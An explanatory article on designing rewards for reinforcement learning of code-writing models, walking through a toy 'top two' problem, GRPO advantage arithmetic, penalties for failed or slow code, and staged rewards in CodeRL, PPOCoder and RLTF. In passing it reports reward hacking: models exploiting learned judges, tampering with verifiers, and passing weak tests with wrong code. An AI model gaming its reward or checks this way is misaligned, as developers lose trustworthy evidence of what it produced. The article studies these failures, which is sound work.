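# Reward design for code: rewarding correct programs and penalising suboptimal ones

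## How a program is turned into a reward

Large language models learn to write code in stages. The first and longest stage trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, including source code from public repositories. These repositories contain both working and broken programs, and a model that predicts them well will produce both. Developers therefore add a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs them, and software converts the outcome into a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

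*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about such training runs, separates the later stages of training by who or what judges the model's output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies examples. Preference tuning relies on a learned judge, usually a second model trained on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an ordinary program as the judge, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on a number. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the objective of preference-based training but replaced the learned judge with a checking function. This function gives a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Tulu 3* used it on mathematics and on instructions that software can check. For code, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) ran answers to programming-contest problems against predefined tests.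 DeepSeek-AI did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, a failure known as reward hacking.

### One problem, five programs

A toy problem is enough to follow the whole path. The prompt asks for a Python function that takes a list of two or more integers and returns the two largest, biggest first, counting repeated values separately. Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning a source of sampled programs: it gives every possible answer some probability, so five requests can produce five different programs. Each sampled answer, with whatever reasoning the model writes before the code, is a rollout. Suppose five rollouts end like this:

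```python
# The unparseable program: no colon after the function header
def top_two(xs)
    return sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:2]

# The crashing program: sort() returns None, which Python cannot slice
def top_two(xs):
    return xs.sort(reverse=True)[:2]

# The edge-case program: set() throws away repeated values
def top_two(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)[:2]

# The slow program: compares every pair of numbers
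def top_two(xs):
    xs = list(xs)
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(xs)):
            if xs[j] > xs[i]:
                xs[i], xs[j] = xs[j], xs[i]
    return xs[:2]

# The fast program: one pass, keeping the two largest so far
def top_two(xs):
    a, b = max(xs[0], xs[1]), min(xs[0], xs[1])
    for x in xs[2:]:
        if x > a:
            a, b = x, a
        elif x > b:
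            b = x
    return [a, b]
```

Comparing the text of these programs with a reference answer would rank them badly. The unparseable program is one character away from a good solution, while the slow and fast programs compute the same thing but have hardly a line in common. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reports that the model's wrong programs often scored higher than its correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. The paper instead judges programs by functional correctness, counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests.

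A unit test pairs an input with the output that a right program must return. Let the toy problem have four:

- `[3, 1, 2]` must give `[3, 2]`
- `[-4, -9, -1]` must give `[-1, -4]`
- `[5, 5, 1]` must give `[5, 5]`
- the integers from 0 to 999, shuffled, must give `[999, 998]`

### Running the programs

The training system executes unreviewed programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host machine from faulty or malicious code. Chen and colleagues designed theirs to stop generated code from altering the host, persisting on it, accessing sensitive resources or sending data out. A sandbox also needs a time limit because some programs never finish. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version, a short Python function that writes the candidate program and its tests to a temporary folder and runs them with a three-second limit. The function returns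 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails or the time runs out. A production system also needs safeguards such as a hardened sandbox, resource limits and network isolation.

The verifier is whatever checks the program. Here it is a test suite, but elsewhere it may be a parser, a compiler or a proof checker. Proof checkers need time limits too. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a timeout counts as a failure to verify rather than a fault in the environment.

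On the toy problem, Python rejects the unparseable program before executing it. The crashing program starts but immediately stops with a type error. The edge-case program fails the third test by returning `[5, 1]` and passes the other three. The slow and fast programs pass all four tests.

The slow program passes only because the longest test list is short. For *n* numbers it makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand numbers, which Python finishes in a fraction of a second. If the last test were 100,000 shuffled integers, the program would make about five billion comparisons, which would take minutes, and it would fail a three-second limit despite being correct. An ordinary correctness reward therefore already penalises slowness. The penalty is all-or-nothing, and the size of the largest test and the time limit determine how slow a program must be to fail.

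Tasks bigger than a single function need more steps. The pipeline in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) builds an environment for each rollout, confirms that it starts in the intended state, and lets the model work within limits on turns and time. After the model has finished, the pipeline copies in the final checker, runs it and deletes it, so the model never has access to its own tests. The reward is again pass or fail. Before training, the developers tried all 14,601 environments this way and marked 6.9% as invalid. Most of these failed their own starting check, and no policy could have earned a reward in them.

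### From test results to a number

The simplest and most common rule gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, treats this binary reward as the standard one for code. The rule gives 0 to programs that crash, fail to parse or fail only on an edge case, and 1 to any program that passes every test, whether it is fast or slow. Some researchers use −1 instead of 0, as in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

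A pass-rate reward gives partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define it as the fraction of a problem's tests that a program passes, so the edge-case program earns 0.75. A staged reward rises as a program parses, compiles, runs and passes tests, so the crashing program earns more than the unparseable one. The early system CodeRL used a staged reward.

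Tests also supply the usual yardstick for a finished model, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes every test. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* programs, counting the *c* that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of *k* programs contains only failures. With five programs of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 0.7. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, which is too low. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with 7.7 tests each on average, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Like the binary reward, pass@k credits a slow program and a fast one equally.

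### From a number to a change in the model

A reward of 1 carries little information alone. If every attempt at a problem earns 1, training has no reason to prefer any of them. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward and use the difference, the advantage. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same problem and measures each against the others:

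*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, *μ* is the mean reward of the group and *σ* is its standard deviation. The binary rewards of the five programs are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each failing program has an advantage of −0.82, and each passing program has an advantage of +1.22.

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a rollout. The crashing program's first line is correct, but it becomes less likely along with the faulty second line. It regains probability only because the slow and fast programs begin with the same line. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step and ran 10,400 steps, so such errors have many chances to average out.

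In this group, the program with a missing colon is penalised as much as the one that mishandles ties, and the slow program gets the same advantage as the fast one. Adding the test with 100,000 numbers changes the rewards to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The slow program's advantage then falls from +1.22 to −0.5, the same as that of the program that does not parse, and the fast program's rises to +2.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division by *σ*, which leaves advantages of −0.4 and +0.6 for the original five rewards. They argued that dividing by *σ* gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, because *σ* is small when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, also removes a division by answer length that had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers.

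In both versions, a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update for that problem, because every advantage is zero. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a binary reward produces such a group with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, the probability with eight rollouts is about 66%. Across a large collection of mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight have all-equal rewards. Pass-rate rewards are appealing largely because they can avoid this by giving two failing programs different rewards.

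### Four claims about a program

Four claims about a program are easy to confuse: that it compiles, that it passes the tests, that it is semantically correct, and that it is good code. Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, write that "programs that pass unit tests can be deemed functionally correct". This is harmless with the toy problem's four tests. But without the third test, the one with the repeated 5, the edge-case program would pass the other three, and its reward would rise from 0 to 1 even though it is still wrong.

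| Program | Compiles | Passes the tests | Semantically correct | Good code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable | No | No | No | No |
| Crashing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edge-case | Yes | Only if no test repeats the largest value | No | No |
| Slow | Yes | Only if it beats the time limit | Yes | Not beside the fast program |
| Fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | On speed, yes; on clarity, arguable |

Automatic checks can establish whether a program compiles and whether it passes tests. How much compiling shows depends on the language. In Python, it shows little more than that the text parses, whereas a Java compiler also checks types and so would have rejected the equivalent of the crashing program. According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), a binary reward based on test results is reliable only if the test suite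 is complete and its expected outputs can be trusted.

No finite suite fully meets that condition for the toy problem. A program is semantically correct if it does what the specification requires on every valid input, and there are infinitely many lists of integers. Passing tests therefore cannot prove that a program is correct, although a failed test can show that it isn't. Correctness also depends on a clear specification. If the task had been only to return "the two largest numbers", 5 and 1 would have been a defensible answer for `[5, 5, 1]`, and the edge-case program might have been the right one.

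*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three conditions for trusting a verifier: the check must run properly, its acceptance conditions must represent the task, and the policy must be unable to tamper with it. The deleted test violates the second condition, but the check still runs properly, so the error is hard to notice during training.

Whether code is good can't be checked mechanically in the same way. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) names security vulnerabilities, maintainability, readability, efficiency and consistent style among the qualities that tests of functional correctness leave out. Most of these are matters of degree and need a standard of comparison. The slow program is noticeably slower than the fast one on long lists, but not on a list of twenty numbers. The unparseable program, once its missing colon is restored, is a single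 line that sorts the list and takes the first two entries. Sorting does more work than the fast program's one pass, yet many reviewers would prefer that line because they can see at a glance that it is right. To turn "good" into a number, somebody has to choose which quality to measure, which program to compare against and what size of input to use.

Anyone designing a reward for code has to decide whether to reward compiling, passing the available tests, or evidence that is harder to get, that the program is correct on untested inputs. They also have to decide how much to reward code that works but is worse than an available alternative. Under a binary reward, a slow but correct program gets the same reward as a fast one if the time limit is loose, and the same as a program with a syntax error if the limit is tight.

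## Theory: what a negative reward does in training

In a group-relative method such as GRPO, the effect of a reward depends on whether it is above or below the group's mean, not on its sign. Giving slow code a negative reward therefore may not discourage it, because a reward of −0.5 can fall on either side of the mean.

### Only differences within a group count

Suppose a designer adds the same constant *c* to every reward. The group's mean also rises by *c*, so the difference stays the same:

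(*r*ᵢ + *c*) − (*μ* + *c*) = *r*ᵢ − *μ*

The standard deviation measures spread, so it doesn't change either. The five programs for the two-largest-numbers problem earned 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting 1 turns these into −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0. No program now has a positive reward, yet the advantages are still −0.82 for a failure and +1.22 for a pass. The same holds for RLOO, a related algorithm that Li and colleagues trained with alongside GRPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the others. For *N* rollouts, the difference is *N*/(*N* − 1) times (*r*ᵢ − *μ*), so it always has the same sign as *r*ᵢ − *μ*.

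Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards as well. Let failing programs earn *L* and passing programs earn a higher value *H*, and let *p* be the share that pass. The mean is *L* + *p*(*H* − *L*) and the standard deviation is (*H* − *L*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives

*A*(pass) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)  and  *A*(fail) = −√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Neither expression contains *L* or *H*, so rewards of 0 and 1, of −1 and +1, or of −10 and +3 all produce the same training. Without the division, the gap *H* − *L* scales every update, much as a learning rate would, but cannot change the update's direction.

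The sign of the raw reward matters more in algorithms without a baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE, an older method that in its plain form multiplies each sample's update by its raw reward. In plain REINFORCE, a reward of −1 makes a sampled program less likely, while a reward of 0 produces no update. Even so, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update over many samples, because pushing every possible program up or down equally leaves their probabilities unchanged.

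With only two reward levels, the mean lies between them, so every pass gets a positive advantage and every failure a negative one. With a third level, the middle reward can fall above or below the mean, so its advantage can be positive or negative.

### Three levels: wrong, slow and fast

Let wrong code earn −1, correct but slow code earn *s*, and correct and fast code earn +1. Write *w*, *l* and *f* for the shares of wrong, slow and fast programs in a group, so that *w* + *l* + *f* = 1. The mean reward is

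*μ* = −*w* + *sl* + *f*

Without division by the standard deviation, the slow program's advantage is *s* − *μ* = *s*(1 − *l*) + *w* − *f*. Since 1 − *l* equals *w* + *f*, this becomes

*A*(slow) = *s*(*w* + *f*) + *w* − *f*

The same steps give −*l*(1 + *s*) − 2*f* for a wrong program and 2*w* + *l*(1 − *s*) for a fast one. The results for two groups of eight show how much the composition of the group matters:

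| Group | *s* | Wrong | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 3 slow, 1 fast | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 wrong, 3 slow, 1 fast | 0 | −0.625 | +0.375 | +1.375 |
| 4 wrong, 3 slow, 1 fast | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +1.75 |
| 1 wrong, 4 slow, 3 fast | +1 | −1.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 wrong, 4 slow, 3 fast | 0 | −1.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 wrong, 4 slow, 3 fast | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 |

At *s* = 0, training makes the slow program more likely in the first group and less likely in the second, although its reward is neutral in both. Setting *A*(slow) to zero gives the value of *s* at which the sign flips:

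*s*\* = (*f* − *w*)/(*f* + *w*)

The flipping point is −0.6 for the first group and +0.5 for the second. A penalty of −0.5 for slow code would therefore still encourage it in the first group, where its advantage would be +0.0625. The number of slow programs affects the size of the advantage but not the flipping point, which depends only on the ratio of fast to wrong programs.

As a policy improves, wrong programs become rarer and fast ones more common, so the flipping point climbs from near −1 towards +1. A fixed *s* between those values acts as a reward early in training and as a penalty later. The designer may want this, since the policy first learns to write working code and then to write faster code. But on problems the policy mostly solves, training eventually makes slow working programs less likely. A slow program in such a group still has a higher advantage than a wrong one (−0.25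 against −1.25 at *s* = 0), so the update penalises it less.

The harshest penalty for slowness, *s* = −1, removes the signal for correctness on problems that the policy can solve only slowly. In a group with no fast program, a slow program's advantage is *w*(*s* + 1) and a wrong program's is −*l*(*s* + 1), so both are zero when *s* = −1. A group of five wrong programs and three slow but correct ones then produces no update. At *s* = 0, the same group gives +0.625 to the slow programs and −0.375 to the wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the *s* = −1 design, the collapsed reward, in its comparison. At the opposite extreme, *s* = +1, a group containing only slow and fast programs produces no update.

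Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change any of these signs, but it can remove the effect of *s* on the sizes. The group of five wrong and three slow programs has only two reward levels, so *s* cancels out. The slow programs get +1.29 whether *s* is +1 or −0.99, but they get zero when *s* is exactly −1. The size of the penalty matters only when all three kinds of program are in the same group.

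A wrong program can't get a positive advantage as long as every wrong program earns the lowest reward, but it can get one when some wrong programs earn more than others. Under a pass-rate reward, the five toy programs earn 0, 0, 0.75, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.55, so the edge-case program gets an advantage of +0.2 despite being wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a real run, which trained a model to judge which of two candidate answers was correct, rather than to write code. The possible rewards were 1, 0.5, −1 and −2. In one example, the model preferred the wrong answer and earned −1, but the group's mean was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. Failures with positive advantages made up 18% of a batch from early in training.

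Their remedy keeps the baseline from falling below a correctness threshold, which they set at 0. The judge in the example then gets −1. The effect on results was small. After training on coding problems, pass@16 on coding was 87.2%, against 87.8% for GRPO, and pass@16 on mathematics was 90.1%, against 88.8%. The remedy also does not protect slow code. Applied to the two groups in the table at *s* = 0, it would give the slow program an advantage of 0 in the first and −0.25 in the second, so training would never make slow but correct code more likely.

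### Where the probability goes

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Pushing one token down therefore pushes others up. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* works out which ones. If the model sampled token *y*, with probability *π*(*y*), and the answer failed, the update changes the logits in proportion to

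−*π*(*y*)(1 − *π*(*y*)) for the sampled token, and +*π*(*v*)*π*(*y*) for every other token *v*

A penalty raises the logit of each alternative token in proportion to the probability that token already had. The edge-case program went wrong when it wrote `set` after `sorted(`. Suppose the policy gave `set` a probability of 0.6 at that point, `xs` 0.3, `list` 0.09 and everything else 0.01. A penalty lowers the logit of `set` by 0.24 and raises the others by 0.18, 0.054 and 0.006. Most of the gain goes to `xs`, which happens to lead to a correct program. The gain doesn't depend on correctness, so `xs` would have gained just as much if it had led to another bug.

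Roughly the same arithmetic applies to whole programs. If a policy writes a slow program 60% of the time, a wrong one 30% and a fast one 10%, penalising a sampled slow program raises the wrong program's logit three times as much as the fast one's. Training then leads to faster code only if other samples make the fast program more likely or the wrong one less likely. The main theoretical difficulty with penalising working code is that the alternatives include wrong programs, which a weak policy may be more likely to produce than fast ones.

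When the model is almost certain of a token, such as the `def` that opens a Python function, the factor 1 − *π*(*y*) is close to zero, so a penalty hardly changes the token's probability. Failed programs contain a lot of correct syntax, and this is one reason why penalising every token in them does not quickly destroy a model's ability to write code.

*Learning from Failures* (2026) proposes reusing failed answers to teach a model to correct mistakes, which gives it some of the guidance toward a right answer that a penalty lacks.

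### Training on failures alone

The most direct way to test what penalties can do is to train on them alone, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* did for mathematics. It gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and separated training into two methods. Positive sample reinforcement updates the model only on correct answers, and negative sample reinforcement only on incorrect ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem.

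The experiment had to run without the usual normalisation of advantages. With the correct answers removed, every remaining reward is −1, so subtracting the mean would have left nothing to learn from. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an absolute penalty, which GRPO does not apply because it measures each reward relative to the group mean.

Training on failures alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on the MATH test set from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to GRPO's 76.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on failures matched the untrained model at 96.9%, while GRPO fell to 95.5% and training on successes alone to 91.2%. The researchers attribute this to diversity, because rewarding a correct answer takes probability away from other correct answers, while penalising a wrong one spreads probability over the alternatives. On the AIME 2025 contest set, training on failures alone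 raised pass@256 from 46.7% to 53.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, training on failures alone and GRPO gave almost identical results on MATH, with pass@1 of 94.0% and 93.9%, and training on successes alone gave no improvement.

Despite these different results, the two halves are mathematically close. One maximises the probability of a correct answer and the other minimises the probability of an incorrect one. These probabilities sum to one, so the two objectives differ only by a constant when taken over all possible answers. The difference in results must come from the practical approximations: sampling a finite number of answers, making several updates from each batch, clipping large changes, and averaging over tokens. These details vary between training runs, which makes the finding harder to apply to other settings.

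The paper tested only two models, both from the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics before any reinforcement learning. The method depends on good answers already being among the likely alternatives. Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of update steps. A version that kept the correct answers but gave them a tenth of the weight did not decline, and reached a pass@1 of 76.6% on MATH.

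For code, the closest work to a replication is *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming problems using only the public tests, the few examples that come with a problem statement. Passing so few tests is weak evidence of correctness, so they did not reward passing programs. Their method, NOPO, also limits the penalty on failed programs in two ways. The penalty fades once a program's probability has dropped well below its level in a reference copy of the model. It also scales with the share of programs in the group that passed, so a group with four passes out of 16 gets a weight of 0.25 and a group with none gets zero. They added this weighting because a group containing only failures gives no grounded direction in which to move probability.

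That weighting brings NOPO close to GRPO. With a 0/1 reward and no division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives a failed program an advantage of −*p*, where *p* is the share of programs that passed. NOPO starts with the same push on failures but leaves out the push on successes. Comparing the two methods on code therefore indicates roughly how much the successes contribute. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH.

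| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 25.0 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Failures only (NOPO on code) | 75.7 | 96.9 | 26.9 | 67.0 |
| Failures weighted above successes | 76.6 | 96.7 | 22.4 | 63.6 |

The benefit with many attempts carries over to code and is larger there, but the benefit with one attempt mostly disappears. On CodeContests, GRPO raised pass@1 by 12 percentage points and NOPO by fewer than two, while the version that weights failures more heavily fell below the base model. On LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, pass@1 was 29.4% for GRPO, 26.0% for the base model and 25.3% for NOPO. NOPO overtook GRPO at four attempts on LiveCodeBench and at eight on CodeContests. Someone who can run many candidates through a good test suite might therefore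 prefer the penalised model, but someone who needs the first attempt to work would not.

This experiment differs from the mathematics study in its method, models and verifier quality, so the weaker pass@1 cannot be attributed to the switch from mathematics to code. Xu and colleagues also tried plain failures-only training on TACO, another set of programming problems, and it did worse than NOPO both there and on other code benchmarks. These experiments support penalties for programs that fail. None of them penalised code that worked, so extending the penalties to slow programs is an extrapolation.

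### Bonuses and the best policy

A designer may also add rewards to guide the policy, such as a small bonus for code that compiles. Researchers call this reward shaping, and a known risk is that the learner may pursue the bonus instead of the goal. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) describes early learners that gained reward by repeatedly revisiting a rewarded area, because leaving it carried no penalty.

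Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this. The designer gives every state a number *Φ*, its potential, and pays the learner the change in potential at each step:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

Here *s* is the current state (not the slow program's reward), *s*′ is the next one, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Moving to a better state earns a bonus and moving back loses the same amount, apart from the discount, so going in circles earns nothing. They proved that adding *F* never changes which policy is best and that, without more knowledge of the task, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling them or shifting them by a constant.

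For a model writing code, a state is the text so far and a step adds one token. Grześ examined what happens when an episode ends, as it does with a finished program. Over an episode of *N* steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, and the total return becomes

*U*(shaped) = *U* + *γ*ᴺ*Φ*(*s*_N) − *Φ*(*s*₀)

The last term depends only on the starting state, here the problem statement, so it is the same for every program. The middle term depends on the final state, which differs between programs. In his example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With no discount, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner is trained to reach the ending with a reward of 0. The guarantee holds only if the potential of every final state is zero.

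A bonus given once for a finished program is a potential at the end of the episode, and it has to be zero because nothing later cancels it. Only a bonus that is the same for every program is safe regardless of the task, and such a bonus has no effect in GRPO.

Losing the guarantee is not necessarily harmful. If every compiling program gets an extra 0.3, correct programs get it too and still score highest. A speed bonus that wrong programs can also collect is riskier. If correctness is worth 1 and speed adds up to 1.5, a fast wrong program can outscore a slow correct one, and a policy that rarely achieves both may get more reward by giving up correctness. A speed bonus is also meant to change which policy is best, because a binary reward gives slow and fast programs the same score if both pass. The theorem is more useful for checking bonuses for compiling or passing some of the tests, which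 should help the policy learn without changing which policy is best.

Even shaping that meets the conditions cannot help ordinary GRPO, which adds up a rollout's rewards and gives every token the same advantage. With no discount and a zero potential at the end, a rollout's shaping rewards add up to −*Φ*(*s*₀), a constant that disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. To benefit, an algorithm has to credit individual steps, as PPO can with its second network. Partial credit in GRPO therefore works by changing how finished programs rank, and Li and colleagues found that the resulting updates often conflict.

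### Noise, limited capability and faulty verifiers

The formulas take the shares of wrong, slow and fast programs as given, but in training those shares come from a small sample. If a policy writes a fast program one time in eight, about 34% of its groups of eight will contain no fast program, and at *s* = −1 those groups give no update. The sign of a slow program's advantage can also change from one group to the next, even if the policy doesn't change. Garg and colleagues estimated true mean rewards for 80 tasks from 128 rollouts each, then drew groups of eight from those rollouts. In nearly half the cases, the group's mean was below the estimated true mean, which inflated every advantage in the group.

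Measuring speed also adds noise. If timing errors swap the labels "slow" and "fast" with probability *e*, the expected difference between their rewards shrinks from 1 − *s* to (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *s*), so a 25% error rate halves it. Timing errors can be large. When Chambon and colleagues retimed unchanged code on the machines running the training, its ranking against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average.

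If the policy never samples a fast program, *f* is zero in every group, and the reward can only separate slow programs from wrong ones, whatever the value of *s*. The algebra shows which way each update pushes the policy, but it does not predict whether the model can produce a faster algorithm or how many updates it would take to make one common.

If the verifier is faulty, *w* is the share of programs it rejects, not the share that are wrong. Xu and colleagues found that, before training, 20.7% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests on CodeContests were wrong, as were 64.5% of those that passed on TACO. In a group scored as 4 wrong, 3 slow and 1 fast, if the "fast" program is actually a wrong one that the verifier accepted, it gets +1.375 at *s* = 0, the largest push in the group. Xu and colleagues argue that the verifier's error rate rises during training, as the policy learns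 to pass the checks it faces.

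## Training runs that reward code for parsing, compiling and running

The models that researchers were training on contest problems in 2022 solved only about 2% of them at the first attempt, so a binary pass-or-fail reward would have given them little to learn from. Staged rewards rank failed programs by whether they parse, compile and run, so a model can still learn when none of its programs pass.

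### CodeRL's four levels

In 2022, Le, Wang and colleagues, in *CodeRL*, gave each sampled program one of four rewards:

| Outcome | Reward | Toy programs with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 | Unparseable |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 | Crashing |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 | Edge-case |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | Slow, fast |

One training run used CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, and APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing, and each problem has about 20 test cases. The model first learned to copy reference solutions, for up to ten passes through the training set. It was then trained with reinforcement learning and the supervised objective together, weighted equally.

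CodeRL subtracts a baseline from these values. The baseline is the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. If that program crashes, a sampled program that fails a test gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes the sampled program more likely even though it is wrong. If the baseline program passes, the same failure gets −1.3. Le and colleagues intended wrong programs to sometimes get positive rewards, so that the model could explore imperfect programs as long as they improve on its usual answer.

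A second, smaller network, the critic, learns to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. To spread the result over the tokens, CodeRL multiplies each token's update by the probability that the critic gives, at that point in the text, to the outcome the program actually had. The crashing program's first line is compatible with any outcome, so a good critic would give a crash a low probability there and a higher one after `xs.sort(reverse=True)[`. Most of the penalty would then fall on the faulty line.

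The finished CodeRL system solved 2.57% of the APPS test problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.82% for GPT-J, a model with nearly eight times as many parameters, after fine-tuning on the same data. Reinforcement learning accounts for little of this lead. Better pretraining had already raised CodeT5's score after supervised training from 1.30% to 2.00%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 2.20%, a net gain of ten problems out of 5,000 (four fewer at the introductory level and fourteen more at the middle level). The rest came from a procedure that runs when the model answers, which tests draft programs on the examples in the problem statement and regenerates them from their most promising beginnings.

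The comparison with the supervised model may slightly understate the benefit of reinforcement learning, because further supervised training lowered that model's score to 1.50%, probably through overfitting. But the critic seems to have mattered more than the reward scale. With the four rewards and the baseline but no critic, the model scored 1.62%, below its starting score. All of these versions used the same four rewards, so comparing them doesn't show whether ranking the failures was better than treating them alike.

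### Resemblance, faulty lines and unexecuted code

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes PPOCoder, which keeps the four values and adds three terms. The first is the share of sub-trees in the reference solution's syntax tree that also appear in the sampled program's. A syntax tree represents a program as nested statements and expressions. The second term makes the same comparison for data flow, the record of which variables get their values from which others. The third, a KL penalty, lowers the reward at each token according to how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Where a dataset has no tests, a program earns +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise.

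The two matching scores each range from 0 to 1 and have the same weight as the test result, so a wrong program that resembles the reference can outscore a correct one that doesn't. Suppose the reference for the two-largest-numbers problem is the one-line sort. The edge-case program differs from it only by a call to `set`. If its matching scores were 0.8 and 0.9, it would earn −0.3 + 1.7 = 1.4. The fast program, with matching scores of 0.1 each, would earn 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

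PPOCoder's most striking result was on a task of filling in the last 25 tokens of a Python function, where the share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%. The share that matched the original exactly hardly changed, going from 42.61% to 42.63%. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the model had not switched to trivial code, since its completions still resembled the originals as closely as before. That seems right, but over half of the completions now compiled without matching the original, and the dataset had no tests to show how many of those were correct. Results were similar for translation between programming languages. For programs translated from Java, the compile rate rose from 64.73% to 86.95%, while CodeBLEU, which measures resemblance to the reference, went from 73.18 to 73.22.

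In an ablation on Java-to-Python translation, the compiler signal alone improved results only slightly, so it was not the main cause of the higher compile rates. Adding the syntax-tree match helped more than adding the data-flow match, and combining all three worked best.

On APPS, where tests were available, PPOCoder solved 1.74% of the problems at the first attempt. Its paper lists CodeRL at 1.71%, one or two problems fewer, but CodeRL's own paper reports 2.57%. PPOCoder's paper gives CodeT5 without reinforcement learning 1.30%, the same score that CodeRL's paper reports for CodeT5 before Le and colleagues improved its pretraining. Differences in the starting model may therefore explain more of the ranking than differences in the reward.

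*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps CodeRL's penalty on the whole program and adds an extra penalty on the line that caused the error, when that line can be identified. Python reports a line number when it stops with an error. For errors with a clear location, such as a type error or an undefined name, RLTF applies an extra −0.3 to the tokens of that line. Timeouts and runaway recursion have no single faulty line, so the extra penalty covers the whole program. Indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes get no extra penalty because their causes are too hard to locate. In the crashing program, the extra penalty applies to the `return` line but not to the correct header. RLTF also adds a term that grows with the share of tests passed.

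When a program crashes, the line number helps locate the mistake, but Python reports the line where execution failed, and the mistake may be several lines earlier. The edge-case program never crashes, so Python reports no line number for its misplaced `set`.

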